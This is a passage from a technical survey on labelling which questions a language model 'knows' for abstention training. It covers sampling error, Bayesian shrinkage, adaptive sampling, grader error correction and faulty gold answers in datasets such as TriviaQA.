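Gekhman and colleagues also used the grades to test which questions make good training examples. They fine-tuned the model on 6,142 questions from one grade at a time, with the gold answers as targets, and stopped when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked. They then tested the model on questions of all grades. Training on MaybeKnown questions gave the best accuracy, 43.6%, against 40.5% for HighlyKnown, 39.2% for WeaklyKnown and 37.5% for Unknown. Most of the advantage over HighlyKnown came from MaybeKnown test questions, where accuracy was 69.9% instead of 60.1%. An all-ten rule would replace the gold answers to many MaybeKnown questions with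 "I don't know", so the model would lose many of the training examples that helped it most.

A very low cutoff also has a drawback. When Gekhman and colleagues trained for longer on WeaklyKnown questions, accuracy on HighlyKnown test questions fell from 95.0% to 73.5%. These runs contained no abstentions, so they don't show when a model should abstain. But they do suggest that the best questions to use as examples of answering are those the model gets right more than occasionally but not every time.

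In a separate experiment, half the training questions were Unknown, and the researchers replaced their answers with "I don't know". The resulting model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. A model trained on the gold answers answered every question and got 43.0% right. Per 100 questions, abstention training produced about 7 fewer correct answers and about 35 fewer wrong ones, which is worthwhile if λ is above roughly 0.2.

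Later researchers have reused the grades with changes. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (2025) reduces them to three, for facts the model gets right with every prompt, some prompts or none. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) uses 20 prompts and classifies 46.6% of facts as HighlyKnown and 32.4% as MaybeKnown. In its experiments, training only on HighlyKnown facts appeared to make WeaklyKnown ones harder to recall, which is another reason not to train a model to answer only the questions it always gets right.

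### Labelling parts of an answer

All these schemes give each question one label, which makes little sense when the answer is a biography with nine correct statements and one false one. *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* (Franzmeyer, Sravankumar and colleagues, 2026) labels the parts separately. The pretrained model first writes a full response, which the pipeline splits into fragments, such as statements in a biography or steps in a mathematical solution. A larger model, Llama 3 405B, checks the fragments against reference material. The pipeline deletes only the false statements from a biography, but because each step in a solution depends on the ones before, it cuts everything from the first error onward and writes "Unsure from here." The edited response becomes the training target.

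The setting α controls how cautious the targets are. The pipeline samples five responses to each prompt, ranks them by their share of correct fragments, and uses α to choose which one to edit. A lower α selects a response with a smaller share of correct fragments, so less remains after editing. For Daniel the Stylite, a fifth-century saint, the target at α = 0.4 contains only the date of his death. At α = 0.8, it also includes his approximate year of birth, his sainthood and his feast day.

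Across four models and four subjects (biographies, mathematics, medicine and coding), HALT raised the share of correct fragments by 15% on average. It improved the F1 score, which combines correctness with completeness, by 4% over the relevant baselines. The most cautious version of Llama 3 70B reached 87% correctness, up from 51% after standard fine-tuning. But its responses contained an average of only 25% of the fragments that full answers needed, which is 53% of the completeness that standard fine-tuning achieved.

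If these averages held for all fragments pooled, then for every 100 fragments that full answers needed, the cautious model would give up about 22 correct ones to avoid about 42 wrong ones. It would be the better model for anyone whose λ is above about 0.5. This rough estimate is useful because α alone does not correspond to a value of λ. α selects a rank among five responses, and the same rank can mean high accuracy on an easy prompt and low accuracy on a hard one. Franzmeyer and colleagues also had to train a separate model for each value of α, so a developer can adjust the setting but a user cannot.

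### One fixed cutoff or an adjustable one

A fixed cutoff is practical because it gives every question one target, gives the model one behaviour to learn, and lets testers check the model against one set of labels. If a product has a single purpose and its errors are all about equally harmful, a fixed cutoff based on that harm may be enough. But a general assistant serves people with very different tolerance for error, and Kalai and colleagues point out that no imperfect model can be best for all of them without being given the threshold.

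A modest change to a fixed rule is to keep the cutoff but have the target answer express the model's confidence. Yang and colleagues added a phrase to each known answer, from "I'm really not sure about this, but" to "I'm absolutely certain that", according to the sampled accuracy. With τ still at 0.1, the prudence score rose from 47.7% to 58.9%, while over-conservativeness rose by less than one point. The difference was larger on 1,000 questions about who wrote certain scientific papers from 2023, which the researchers designed to be beyond the model's knowledge. The model trained on plain answers abstained on 34.2% of them, and the one trained with confidence phrases abstained on 79.9%. Another variant, which trains on all ten samples, also did better than the plain labels, and both results indicate that the number of correct samples evidently contains information that a two-way label omits.

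Cheng and colleagues also made the cutoff adjustable. They built ten sets of labels, one for each cutoff τ from 0.1 to 1.0, and an eleventh with a refusal as every target. They began each question with a sentence stating the model's "knowledge expression confidence level", which they set to 1.1 − τ. A level of 0.1 therefore corresponds to the all-ten rule and makes the model cautious, while a level of 1.0 makes it answer freely.

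One model trained on all eleven sets had a higher truthful rate at every cutoff than models trained for that cutoff alone (75.9% versus 74.8% at τ = 1.0). The combined model also trained on more data and with a different learning rate, so the small gain may not come from the stated level at all. But the extra labels needed no extra sampling, since the same ten answers determine the label at every cutoff.

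Without such training, small models mostly ignore a stated threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Telling the models to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 0.75. With that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, so a high abstention rate doesn't show that a model is applying the threshold. Supplying the probability that an answer was correct barely helped, so poor self-knowledge cannot be the only cause. Larger models respond more. Moon describes a 2026 study by Kalai and colleagues in which four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all four still scored worse than if they had always abstained.

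*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that training can produce a clearer response to a stated confidence target, in a model of 4 billion parameters. In reinforcement learning, the model samples a group of replies to each question and learns from their scores. Here the scores follow the same λ rule, and the prompt states the target. He and colleagues trace the failure of earlier attempts to a common step that divides the scores by their standard deviation within the group. If half the replies abstain and half are wrong, the adjusted scores are +1 and −1 whether λ is 1 or 9, so the model can't learn from them how heavily λ penalizes errors.

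Removing the division restores that sign, but λ grows without limit as the target approaches 1, so the largest penalties can dominate training. He and colleagues therefore shrink all the scores for high targets by a common factor, which doesn't change the point at which answering has a higher expected score than abstaining. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, average abstention across eight benchmarks rose from about 19% to 49%, and accuracy on the answered questions rose from about 68% to 81%.

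The model moves in the right direction but falls short of the requested 90%, most of all on hard factual recall. On SimpleQA-Verified, its accuracy missed the stated target by 38 percentage points on average, compared with 39 for a model trained without targets. On HotpotQA, which supplied half the training data, it missed by one point. He and colleagues note that errors on questions like those in SimpleQA often reflect missing facts, so the target has less effect on them, but missing facts are the main reason to train abstention.

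A developer can also apply the threshold outside the model, to a score such as P(True), the probability the model assigns to its own answer being correct. Raising the threshold then can never increase the number of answers. But the score still has to match how often the answers are correct. When Moon calibrated P(True) on TriviaQA and applied it to another set of factual questions, thresholding at 0.75 did worse than telling the model it could abstain.

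Adjustable thresholds are attractive for factual questions but not yet reliable. In the meantime, developers who use a fixed cutoff can choose λ first, derive τ from it and publish both. Storing the number of correct answers with each label also lets them relabel the data for a different λ without sampling again.

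## How many sampled answers a label needs

If a developer runs the same labelling pipeline twice on the same model, some questions will switch between "known" and "unknown" by chance. With the usual ten samples, a question near the cutoff between the two labels has a large chance of being mislabelled.

### The chance of a wrong label

Suppose that the *m* answers to a question are independent and that each has the same chance *p* of being correct. The number of correct answers, *k*, then follows the binomial distribution, like the number of heads in *m* tosses of a weighted coin:

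$$P(k) = \binom{m}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{m-k}$$

The assumption is reasonable because the model starts each answer afresh from the same prompt. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, tested it on data from a 1-billion-parameter model that had answered 500 maths problems 256 times each, in five separate sessions. If the success rates had drifted between sessions, the scores would have varied more than binomial chance predicts. The excess variation was very small, corresponding to a correlation of only 0.0007 between answers. The assumption fits less well when a pipeline changes the worked example before each sample, as Xue and colleagues' does, because each version of the prompt has its own *p* and the count reflects the average.

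The sampled accuracy *k*/*m* equals *p* on average. Its standard error, the typical size of its deviation from *p*, is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m}}$$

If a model has probability *p* = 0.5 of answering a question correctly, the standard error of its accuracy over ten samples is 0.16, so a sampled accuracy of 0.3 or 0.7 would be unsurprising. Halving the standard error takes four times as many samples.

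To find the chance of a wrong label, we add up the probabilities of all the counts that fall on the wrong side of the cutoff. A question gets the label "known" if *k* is at least *m*τ, which happens with probability

$$P(\text{known}) = \sum_{k=\lceil m\tau\rceil}^{m}\binom{m}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{m-k}$$

Here a "known" label is false if *p* is below τ, and an "unknown" label is false if *p* is at or above τ. (Errors by the grader or from the choice of prompt come on top of this.)

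If at least one correct answer in ten earns a question a "known" label, the probability of that label is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>10</sup>. With τ = 0.1, a question with *p* = 0.05 should be "unknown", but it is labeled "known" 40% of the time. A question with *p* = 0.2 should be "known", but it is labeled "unknown" 11% of the time.

Requiring ten correct answers out of ten has the same weakness at the other end. Suppose a developer wants a cutoff just above 0.9, the lowest that requires all ten samples to be correct. A question with *p* = 0.95 is above that cutoff, but 40% of the time at least one of its ten answers is wrong and it is labeled "unknown". A question with *p* = 0.8 is below the cutoff but still passes 11% of the time, when all ten answers happen to be correct.

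The table gives the chance of these errors for other numbers of samples. The last column uses the rule that every sampled answer must be correct, whatever *m* is.

| *m* | Standard error at *p* = 0.5 | τ = 0.1: *p* = 0.05 labelled known | τ = 0.1: *p* = 0.2 labelled unknown | τ = 0.5: *p* = 0.4 labelled known | All *m* correct: *p* = 0.95 labelled unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 5% | 80% | 40% | 5% |
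| 5 | 0.22 | 23% | 33% | 32% | 23% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 40% | 11% | 37% | 40% |
| 30 | 0.09 | 19% | 4% | 18% | 79% |
| 100 | 0.05 | 3% | 0.2% | 3% | 99% |

More samples do not always reduce the error. Up to ten samples, a cutoff of 0.1 requires only one correct answer, so each extra sample gives a question with *p* = 0.05 another chance to pass by luck. The required number of correct answers rises and the error falls only at larger *m*. The last column never improves, because "all correct" becomes stricter with every added sample. "At least one correct" becomes more lenient, so neither rule has a definite meaning until the developer also states *m*.

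How many samples are enough depends mostly on the distance between *p* and the cutoff. To bring the chance of a wrong label down to about 5%, a developer needs roughly

$$m \approx \frac{2.7\,p(1-p)}{(p-\tau)^2}$$

With τ = 0.5, this comes to 65 samples for a question with *p* = 0.4 and about 270 for one with *p* = 0.45. For a question exactly at the cutoff, no number of samples is enough to determine the label.

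The most frequent labelling errors also lose the fewest points. With τ set to match λ, the penalty for a wrong answer, the expected score from answering is (1 + λ)(*p* − τ). A wrong label therefore lowers the expected score by (1 + λ)|*p* − τ| each time somebody asks the question, provided that the trained model behaves as the label prescribes. With λ = 1, τ = 0.5 and ten samples, a question with *p* = 0.45 gets the wrong label about half the time, and the loss is then 0.1 points. For a question with *p* = 0.1 the loss would be 0.8 points, but it gets the wrong label less than once in 600 labellings.

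### What zero correct answers show

Ten wrong answers in a row look like good evidence that the model cannot answer a question. They are weaker evidence than they look. The chance of *m* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*m*</sup>, and setting it to 5% gives the largest *p* that ordinary bad luck could still explain:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/m} \approx \frac{3}{m}$$

(The approximation is good once *m* reaches about 30.) This one-sided 95% upper bound is 0.45 after 5 straight failures, 0.26 after 10, 0.03 after 100 and 0.003 after 1,000. So a model that scored 0 out of 10 on a question might still answer it correctly a quarter of the time.

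Ten failures can't rule out *p* = 0.1 either, since a model with that chance of answering correctly fails ten times in a row 35% of the time. Pushing the upper bound below 0.1 takes 29 failures in a row. Ten correct answers out of ten put the lower bound on *p* at 0.74. At that value, answering is worthwhile only if λ is below about 2.9, but the all-ten rule is meant for developers whose λ is above 9. Pushing the lower bound above 0.9 likewise takes 29 correct answers in a row.

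*Inside-Out* drew 1,000 samples per question, enough for a much firmer statement about the 56% of questions where no sample was correct. Each of those questions probably has a *p* below 0.003.

An upper bound of 0.26 means that the ten failures don't rule out values of *p* up to 0.26, but values near 0.26 may still be unlikely. How likely each value is depends on how common it is in the dataset.

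### Why the same rule errs more on one dataset than another

A pipeline makes few mistakes if most questions are either hopeless or trivial for the model, and many if most are in between. A convenient way to describe the spread of *p* across questions is the Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to

$$p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}$$

The mean of the Beta distribution is α/(α + β). When α = β = 1, the distribution is flat, so every value of *p* is equally common across questions. When both parameters are below 1, it is U-shaped, so values near 0 and 1 are the most common.

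The distribution of success rates across a real benchmark's questions can be strongly U-shaped. Bay and Yearick analysed logs in which Llama 3 70B had answered competition maths problems 10,000 times each. The mean success rate was 0.48, and the correlation between two answers to the same problem was 0.61, because some problems were much easier than others. For a Beta distribution, that correlation equals 1/(α + β + 1), so the two figures give roughly Beta(0.31, 0.33). The shape depends on the model and the questions. Llama 3 8B solved the same kind of problem 27% of the time, and its figures imply about Beta(0.29, 0.79), with far more problems near 0.

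The distribution of *p* may be even more lopsided for trivia. In *Inside-Out*, 56% of questions had no correct sampled answer, and average accuracy was 13%. A Beta distribution that reproduces both figures has parameters of about 0.06 and 0.43. Two summary figures pooled over three models aren't enough to confirm that shape, but they do indicate that most questions had a *p* near zero.

The next table applies the rule of at least one correct answer in ten to all three distributions, with τ = 0.1.

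| Spread of *p* | Questions labelled unknown | False among "unknown" labels | False among "known" labels | False overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, Beta(1, 1) | 9% | 31% | 4% | 7% |
| U-shaped, Beta(0.3, 0.3) | 25% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Mostly near zero, Beta(0.06, 0.43) | 75% | 1% | 16% | 5% |

The overall error rate is nearly the same on the flat and lopsided datasets, but the kind of error differs. On the flat dataset, the model answers nearly a third of the questions with an "I don't know" target correctly at least a tenth of the time. On the lopsided dataset, almost all of those targets are right, but about one in six "known" labels comes from a lucky correct answer to a question with *p* below 0.1. A developer who reports only the overall rate would miss this difference.

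At a cutoff of 0.5, the dataset's shape has a larger effect on the total share of false labels, because a U-shaped dataset has few questions near the cutoff. With ten samples per question, 12% of the labels are false on the flat dataset and 6% on the U-shaped one. With one random sample per question, the figures are 25% and 13%.

Putting the average *p* into the formula instead of using the distribution gives the wrong answer. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026), which fits Beta distributions to counts out of ten, points out that using the mean overstates the chance of at least one success in several tries whenever questions differ in difficulty. If every question had *p* = 0.5, 99.9% of them would get at least one correct answer in ten. The flat and U-shaped datasets also have a mean of 0.5, but only 91% and 75% of their questions would.

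### Perfect scores sampled again

If a developer takes all the questions that scored ten out of ten and samples ten new answers to each, the average score will drop. Some of the questions had a *p* of 0.8 or 0.9 and scored ten by luck, and that luck doesn't carry over to the new samples. This is regression to the mean, which appears whenever somebody selects cases for an extreme score and then measures them again.

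On the flat dataset, questions that scored ten out of ten in the first round average 0.92 in the second, and 52% of them are perfect again. On the U-shaped dataset, the average is 0.97, and 81% are perfect again. So if a question is labeled "known" only when all ten answers are correct, 48% of the known questions on the flat dataset and 19% on the U-shaped one would lose the label in a second run. The same percentages of questions that scored zero would get at least one correct answer the next time.

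A single success can be misleading. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a small OpenAI model with web search on 27 questions from GAIA, a test for AI assistants. It answered 17 correctly in one run, but after repeated runs, the most likely number of questions with a success probability above 0.9 was six. Part of the drop comes from a change in decoding, since the single run was greedy and the repeated runs used random sampling. Most of it would be expected even without that change, because one correct answer cannot distinguish a *p* of 0.6 from a *p* of 0.99.

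This optimism also affects labels. If a developer labels questions "known" based on their sampled accuracy and then reports that same accuracy for the group, the figure will be too high. A fresh set of samples gives an unbiased figure.

### Correcting the count

A standard correction, often called shrinkage, pulls extreme scores towards the average of the dataset. It treats the distribution of *p* across questions as a prior, meaning what one would believe about a question before seeing any answers to it. Suppose the prior is Beta(α, β) and the model gets *k* of *m* answers right. Multiplying the prior by the binomial probability of that count gives

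$$p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}\times p^{k}(1-p)^{m-k} = p^{\alpha+k-1}(1-p)^{\beta+m-k-1}$$

This is again the form of a Beta distribution, so the updated belief, the posterior, is Beta(α + *k*, β + *m* − *k*). The prior acts like α correct and β wrong answers that the pipeline had already seen. The mean of the posterior is

$$\frac{\alpha+k}{\alpha+\beta+m} = w\,\frac{k}{m} + (1-w)\,\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}, \qquad w = \frac{m}{m+\alpha+\beta}$$

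It is a weighted average of the sampled accuracy and the dataset's mean, and the weight on the sampled accuracy grows with *m*.

After 0 correct answers out of 10, the posterior mean is 1/12, or 0.083, under a uniform prior and 0.3/10.6, or 0.028, under a U-shaped Beta(0.3, 0.3) prior. The first estimate is about three times the second because the U-shaped prior describes a dataset with many more questions that the model always gets wrong.

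A developer can choose the label by comparing the posterior's mean with τ. Only the mean matters for this choice because the expected score from answering is linear in *p*. The posterior also gives the probability that *p* is above τ, and therefore the chance that the label is false.

The prior itself has to come from the data. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, choose the α and β that make the observed counts for all the questions together as probable as possible:

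$$(\hat\alpha,\hat\beta) = \arg\max_{\alpha,\beta>0}\ \prod_i \binom{m_i}{k_i}\frac{B(k_i+\alpha,\;m_i-k_i+\beta)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}$$

Here *B* is the Beta function, the constant that makes a Beta density integrate to 1, and question *i* has *k*<sub>*i*</sub> correct answers out of *m*<sub>*i*</sub>. Each factor is the binomial probability of one count, averaged over the values that *p* might have. The result is called the Beta-binomial distribution. A computer finds the maximum quickly because it has only two numbers to fit. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) uses the same method on 57 maths problems, fitting one prior for each model and then computing a posterior for each problem.

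Fitting the prior to the raw sampled accuracies instead of the counts would overstate how much *p* varies, because chance adds to the spread of the accuracies. If *p* is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and each question gets ten samples, the accuracies have a variance of 0.100, while *p* has a variance of 0.083. Sampled accuracies of exactly 0 also cause trouble, since a Beta density can be zero or infinite there. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025), an earlier analysis that also describes success rates with a Beta distribution, avoided this problem by sorting the accuracies into bins. When Kazdan and colleagues simulated 10,000 problems with *p* spread evenly, the binned fit put too much weight near zero, and the fit to the counts was closer to the true distribution.

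They also tested their method on maths, coding and jailbreaking problems with 10,000 recorded attempts each. It predicted the share of problems solved within many attempts better than older methods did. This validates the fitted distribution as a whole, but a label needs the posterior for a single question, which the test doesn't validate.

### When the correction changes a label

Shrinkage changes fewer labels than one might hope. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, prove that with a uniform prior and equal numbers of trials, the posterior mean ranks models in exactly the same order as plain average accuracy. For right-or-wrong scoring, their formula turns an average accuracy *a* over *N* trials into

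$$\mu = \frac{1}{N+2} + \frac{N}{N+2}\,a$$

which always rises with *a*. The same reasoning applies to questions. If every question has the same *m* and the same prior, a question with more correct answers always has the higher posterior mean. The correction can move the number of correct answers that a "known" label requires, but it can never put a question with three correct answers above one with four.

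In the two most common pipelines, correcting the estimate with a posterior mean doesn't change how many correct answers the label requires. At τ = 0.1 with ten samples, one correct answer gives a posterior mean of 0.17 under the uniform prior and 0.12 under Beta(0.3, 0.3), both above the cutoff. Zero correct answers give a mean below it, so the rule is still "at least one of ten". By symmetry, the rule at τ = 0.9 is "all ten".

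With fewer samples, the prior can determine the label. Five correct answers out of five give a posterior mean of 0.86 under the uniform prior, which is below a threshold of τ = 0.9, and 0.95 under Beta(0.3, 0.3), which is above it. With no correct answers out of five, the uniform prior gives a mean of 0.14, so at τ = 0.1 the question would count as known even though the model never answered it correctly. The uniform prior, though often described as assuming nothing, assumes that for 90% of questions the model answers correctly more than 10% of the time.

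The correction becomes more useful when *m* varies between questions. One correct answer out of one and ten out of ten have the same sampled accuracy, but under Beta(0.3, 0.3) their posterior means are 0.81 and 0.97. Xiao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence in Large Language Model Evaluation*, use a cruder fix. They ask each of six reference models 50 questions ten times, and replace an observed 0% with 1% and an observed 100% with 99% to avoid dividing by zero. This is adequate for ranking new models against the reference models, which is their purpose. But the replacement values have no basis in the data as estimates of *p*, because 0 out of 10 and 0 out of 1,000 would both become 1%.

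### What Bayesian evaluation studies found with few samples

These methods come from research on benchmark scores and on how often models show some behaviour. None of the studies uses them to make or check honesty labels, and their results about "few samples" need some adapting before they apply to such labels.

Hariri and colleagues ran 20 models on four mathematics competitions, with 80 trials per question. After ten trials, the ranking of the models agreed closely with the ranking after 80 (Kendall's tau was above 0.90, where 1 means identical rankings). Ten samples may still be too few for a label, because a label depends on a single question, while a benchmark score averages over many questions and much of the chance error cancels out. With 30 questions and ten trials each, the standard error of the average is at most 0.03, while the standard error for a single question can be 0.16.

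Even averages over questions need many trials when the differences are small. Hariri and colleagues used weighted coins to simulate two models with true average success rates of 0.608 and 0.621 on 30 questions. With 80 trials per question, the better model scored higher 84% of the time, and reaching 95% confidence took 199 trials. A single question whose *p* lies that close to a cutoff is much harder to place on the correct side, because there are no other questions to average over.

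They also simulated using an older model's results as a prior for its successor. This made the ranking more accurate when the new model had only a few trials. But when the old results carried too much weight, the ranking later became worse than with a uniform prior. A developer who relabels questions for a new version of a model faces the same risk, since old counts can outweigh evidence of new knowledge.

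Qu, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient MAP Estimation of LLM Judgment Performance with Prior Transfer*, studied groups of language models that judge other models' outputs. For each item, they counted how many of 11 judges were right. The counts peaked near zero and near 11, whereas a binomial distribution with a single *p* for all items has only one peak. Their method, BetaConform, fits a mixture of two Beta-binomials, one for easy items and one for hard ones, and matches the observed counts much better than the single binomial does.

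The two peaks are further evidence that a single average *p* describes such data badly. They don't show that a mixture is necessary, because the comparison was with a plain binomial, and a single U-shaped Beta also has two peaks. Qu and colleagues report an average error margin of about 11% from only ten samples, where each sample is an item with a human label, judged by the whole group. This margin applies to the group's accuracy on a dataset, so it can't be used to judge how well ten answers measure the model's knowledge of one question.

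### Spending samples where they matter

Sampling ten answers for each of the 87,622 TriviaQA training questions produces about 876,000 answers, and sampling 100 for each produces 8.8 million. Many of these are unnecessary because the question's label is already clear.

The pipeline can sometimes draw fewer than ten samples without changing the label. If the rule requires at least one correct answer in ten, sampling can stop at the first correct answer. If it requires all ten to be correct, sampling can stop at the first wrong answer. On the U-shaped dataset, each shortcut reduces the average from ten samples to four. However, the developer no longer has the full counts needed to relabel the data with another cutoff.

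Kher and colleagues go further and use the answers so far to choose which question to sample next. They estimate how many questions have *p* above a threshold, which corresponds to the number a pipeline would call known. For each question they compute γ, the posterior probability that *p* is below the threshold. The variance γ(1 − γ) measures how uncertain the label is, and it is largest when γ is 0.5 and close to zero when γ is near 0 or 1. They next sample the question for which one more answer is expected to reduce this variance most.

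Suppose the threshold is 0.5, the prior is uniform and two questions have five sampled answers each. The first has no correct answers, so γ is 0.98 and another sample would reduce the variance by about 0.0004 on average. The second has two correct answers, so γ is 0.66 and another sample would reduce the variance by about 0.018 on average, roughly 50 times as much. The procedure therefore samples another answer to the second question, updates that question's posterior and compares all the questions again.

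To reach the same accuracy as sampling every question equally often, this procedure needed 43–44% fewer answers on two tests of AI agents and over 50% fewer on MT-Bench, where it estimated how often a judge preferred one model's reply to another's. On JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, it needed no fewer answers when the threshold was a refusal rate of 0.95. The model refused nearly all of the requests almost every time, so none stood out as worth extra samples. With thresholds of 0.8 or lower, the procedure needed 54–84% fewer answers on JailbreakBench.

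The error figures for the agent tests depend on the reference value. Kher and colleagues measured error as the distance from the estimate they would have got from all 20 stored answers per question. On that measure, equal sampling had more than three times the error of adaptive sampling when the budget averaged ten answers per question. Measured against a count of the questions whose observed success rate exceeded the threshold, the errors were nearly the same (1.02 and 1.11 times as large). Twenty answers are too few to make that count reliable, so neither comparison shows how close the estimates came to the true number. The prior also mattered when data were scarce. With an average of two answers per question on the 27 GAIA questions, the choice among five plausible priors changed the typical error by about four questions.

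In a labelling pipeline that borrows the method, a rule that stops sampling when the results are favourable distorts the raw sampled accuracy. For example, if the pipeline samples until the first correct answer, a question with *p* = 0.5 has an average sampled accuracy of 0.69. The posterior avoids this problem because it depends only on the answers, not on why sampling stopped. Kazdan and colleagues show that their method of fitting the prior also remains valid when earlier results determine which questions get more samples. Their own sampling rule gives more samples to the problems with the fewest successes, which suits a cutoff near zero but not one near 0.9.

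The pipeline also needs a limit on the number of samples per question. Two of the 100 JailbreakBench requests were sampled so often that Kher and colleagues had to triple their stock of 100 answers for them. The pipeline could keep sampling a question indefinitely if it is almost exactly on the cutoff, but the developer loses almost nothing by stopping, because a wrong label there does very little harm. Weighting each question's uncertainty by the loss from a wrong label, (1 + λ)|*p* − τ|, would direct the samples to questions that are both uncertain and far enough from the cutoff for a wrong label to matter.

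## Errors that more samples do not remove

Drawing more answers reduces random error, which comes from chance in which answers are drawn, but systematic error stays the same however large the trial count *m* is. If a grader rejects a correct answer every time the model gives it, a thousand samples will produce the same wrong label as ten. The main sources of systematic error are the grader, the gold answer and the prompt.

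### How a grader distorts the count

A grader's sensitivity, *Se*, is the chance that it accepts a correct answer. Its specificity, *Sp*, is the chance that it rejects a wrong one. The answers it accepts are therefore a mixture of correct answers that it recognised and wrong ones that it let through, and the apparent success rate is

$$p_{\text{app}} = p\,Se + (1-p)(1-Sp)$$

As *m* grows, the sampled accuracy approaches this rate instead of *p*. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that the grader makes low success rates look too high and high ones too low.

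If *Sp* is 0.95 and the model never answers a question correctly, the apparent rate is 0.05. If the grading errors are also independent, the chance that at least one of ten wrong answers passes is 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or 40%. Similarly, under the all-ten rule, if *Se* is 0.95, a question that the model always answers correctly does not get the "known" label 40% of the time.

Extra samples can even make labels less accurate. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compares a model grader with human raters on GPT-4o's answers to legal questions, and its figures imply an *Se* of 0.85 and an *Sp* of 0.97. The grader was stricter than the humans and could, for example, reject a correct answer for not being specific enough. With such a grader, a question that the model always answers correctly has an apparent rate of 0.85. At a cutoff of 0.9, the pipeline would label it "unknown" 46% of the time with ten samples,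 90% with 100 and practically always with 1,000.

These calculations assume that grading errors are independent, but errors on the same question often are not. A model tends to repeat its answers, and a string-matching rule always grades the same string the same way. If the model gives the same wrong answer ten times and the grader accepts it, the model scores ten out of ten on that question.

When grading errors cluster, a lenient rule passes fewer questions that the model gets wrong, but it also fails more that the model gets right. Suppose a grader accepts 5% of wrong answers, and a model repeats the same wrong answer each time it is asked a question. Then 5% of those questions pass the one-in-ten rule, compared with 40% if the errors were independent. The same 5% also pass the all-ten rule, which almost none would pass with independent errors. A correct answer that the grader never recognises,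 such as "Barenboim" without the first name, fails even the most lenient rule. Real questions fall somewhere between fully independent and fully repeated errors, because models vary their answers to some questions more than others.

### Inverting the formula

If *Se* and *Sp* are known, solving the formula for *p* gives a correction that epidemiologists have used since 1978 for imperfect medical tests:

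$$p = \frac{p_{\text{app}} + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

The correction requires *Se* + *Sp* to be greater than 1, which means the grader must do better than chance. For the legal grader, an average sampled accuracy of 0.30 becomes 0.27/0.82, or 0.33.

Someone has to estimate *Se* and *Sp* by checking a sample of graded answers by hand. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a grader with an *Se* of 0.9 and an *Sp* of 0.7 accepts 30% of a very large set of answers, and about 200 checked answers are enough for a 95% confidence interval narrower than 0.1. If the grader is good but accepts few answers, most checks should go to wrong answers. The best split is roughly four wrong answers for each correct one when the grader accepts 20% and errs equally often in both directions.

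The correction increases random error because dividing by *Se* + *Sp* − 1 magnifies chance variation in the sampled accuracy. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when this denominator is small. With an *Se* of 0.9 and an *Sp* of 0.7, dividing by this denominator multiplies the standard error by about 1.7.

For a single question, the corrected *p* can fall below 0 or above 1. With the legal grader, ten accepted answers out of ten give a corrected *p* of 1.18, and none out of ten give a negative value. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the correction to estimate how often different reviewers' comments are similar, sets negative estimates to zero. It also lists as a limitation the assumption that *Se* and *Sp* are the same for every item. Clustered errors violate that assumption, since the grader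 may be right every time on one question and wrong every time on another.

The correction therefore works much better for averages over a dataset than for labels on individual questions. Like shrinkage with equal trial counts, it can move the cutoff but not reorder the questions, so it can't show which of two questions with the same count was affected by a grading error.

### When the gold answer is wrong

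A grader can agree with people almost perfectly and still mark true answers wrong. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026), two annotators checked 400 short answers that Gemini 2.5 Flash had graded. Kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.97 between the grader and one annotator, 0.93 between the grader and the other, and 0.95 between the two annotators. But the annotators, like the grader, compared each answer with the dataset's gold answer, so these figures don't measure mistakes in the gold answers.

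*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) notes that graders relying only on gold answers inherit the gaps in those answers, but graders given no gold answer tend to accept too many wrong answers.

*Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets* (2025) sorts the faults in gold answers into three kinds, and each affects labels differently:

- Some gold answers are simply incorrect. One dataset gives "2005" as the answer to where Andy Murray started playing tennis. A model that knows the place scores zero, and training teaches it to abstain.
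- Others are outdated. To the question of who is president of Peru now, the gold answer is Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016. A model with newer information gets an "unknown" label, while a model that still names Humala gets a "known" one.
- Others are incomplete. One question asks for an American actress known for a film in which she starred, and the dataset accepts only Lindsay Lohan. A model that spreads its answers over several suitable actresses gets a low score even if all of them are correct.

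*A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that TriviaQA also has outdated and inaccurate gold answers. *What's in a Name?* (2021) showed that its lists of accepted answers were incomplete. The researchers added alternative names to the lists and examined 50 answers that went from being graded wrong to being graded right. All 50 were correct. *ECUAS$_n$* (2026) describes automatic grading on TriviaQA as fragile and uses a hand-checked subset of 455 questions instead.

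None of this gives an error rate for all of TriviaQA. As a rough comparison, *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) removed 12% of its questions, going from 1,218 to 1,073, while reconciling conflicting sources. Sources can disagree even when the gold answer is right, so the share of wrong gold answers may be lower than 12%.

### One training method with three graders

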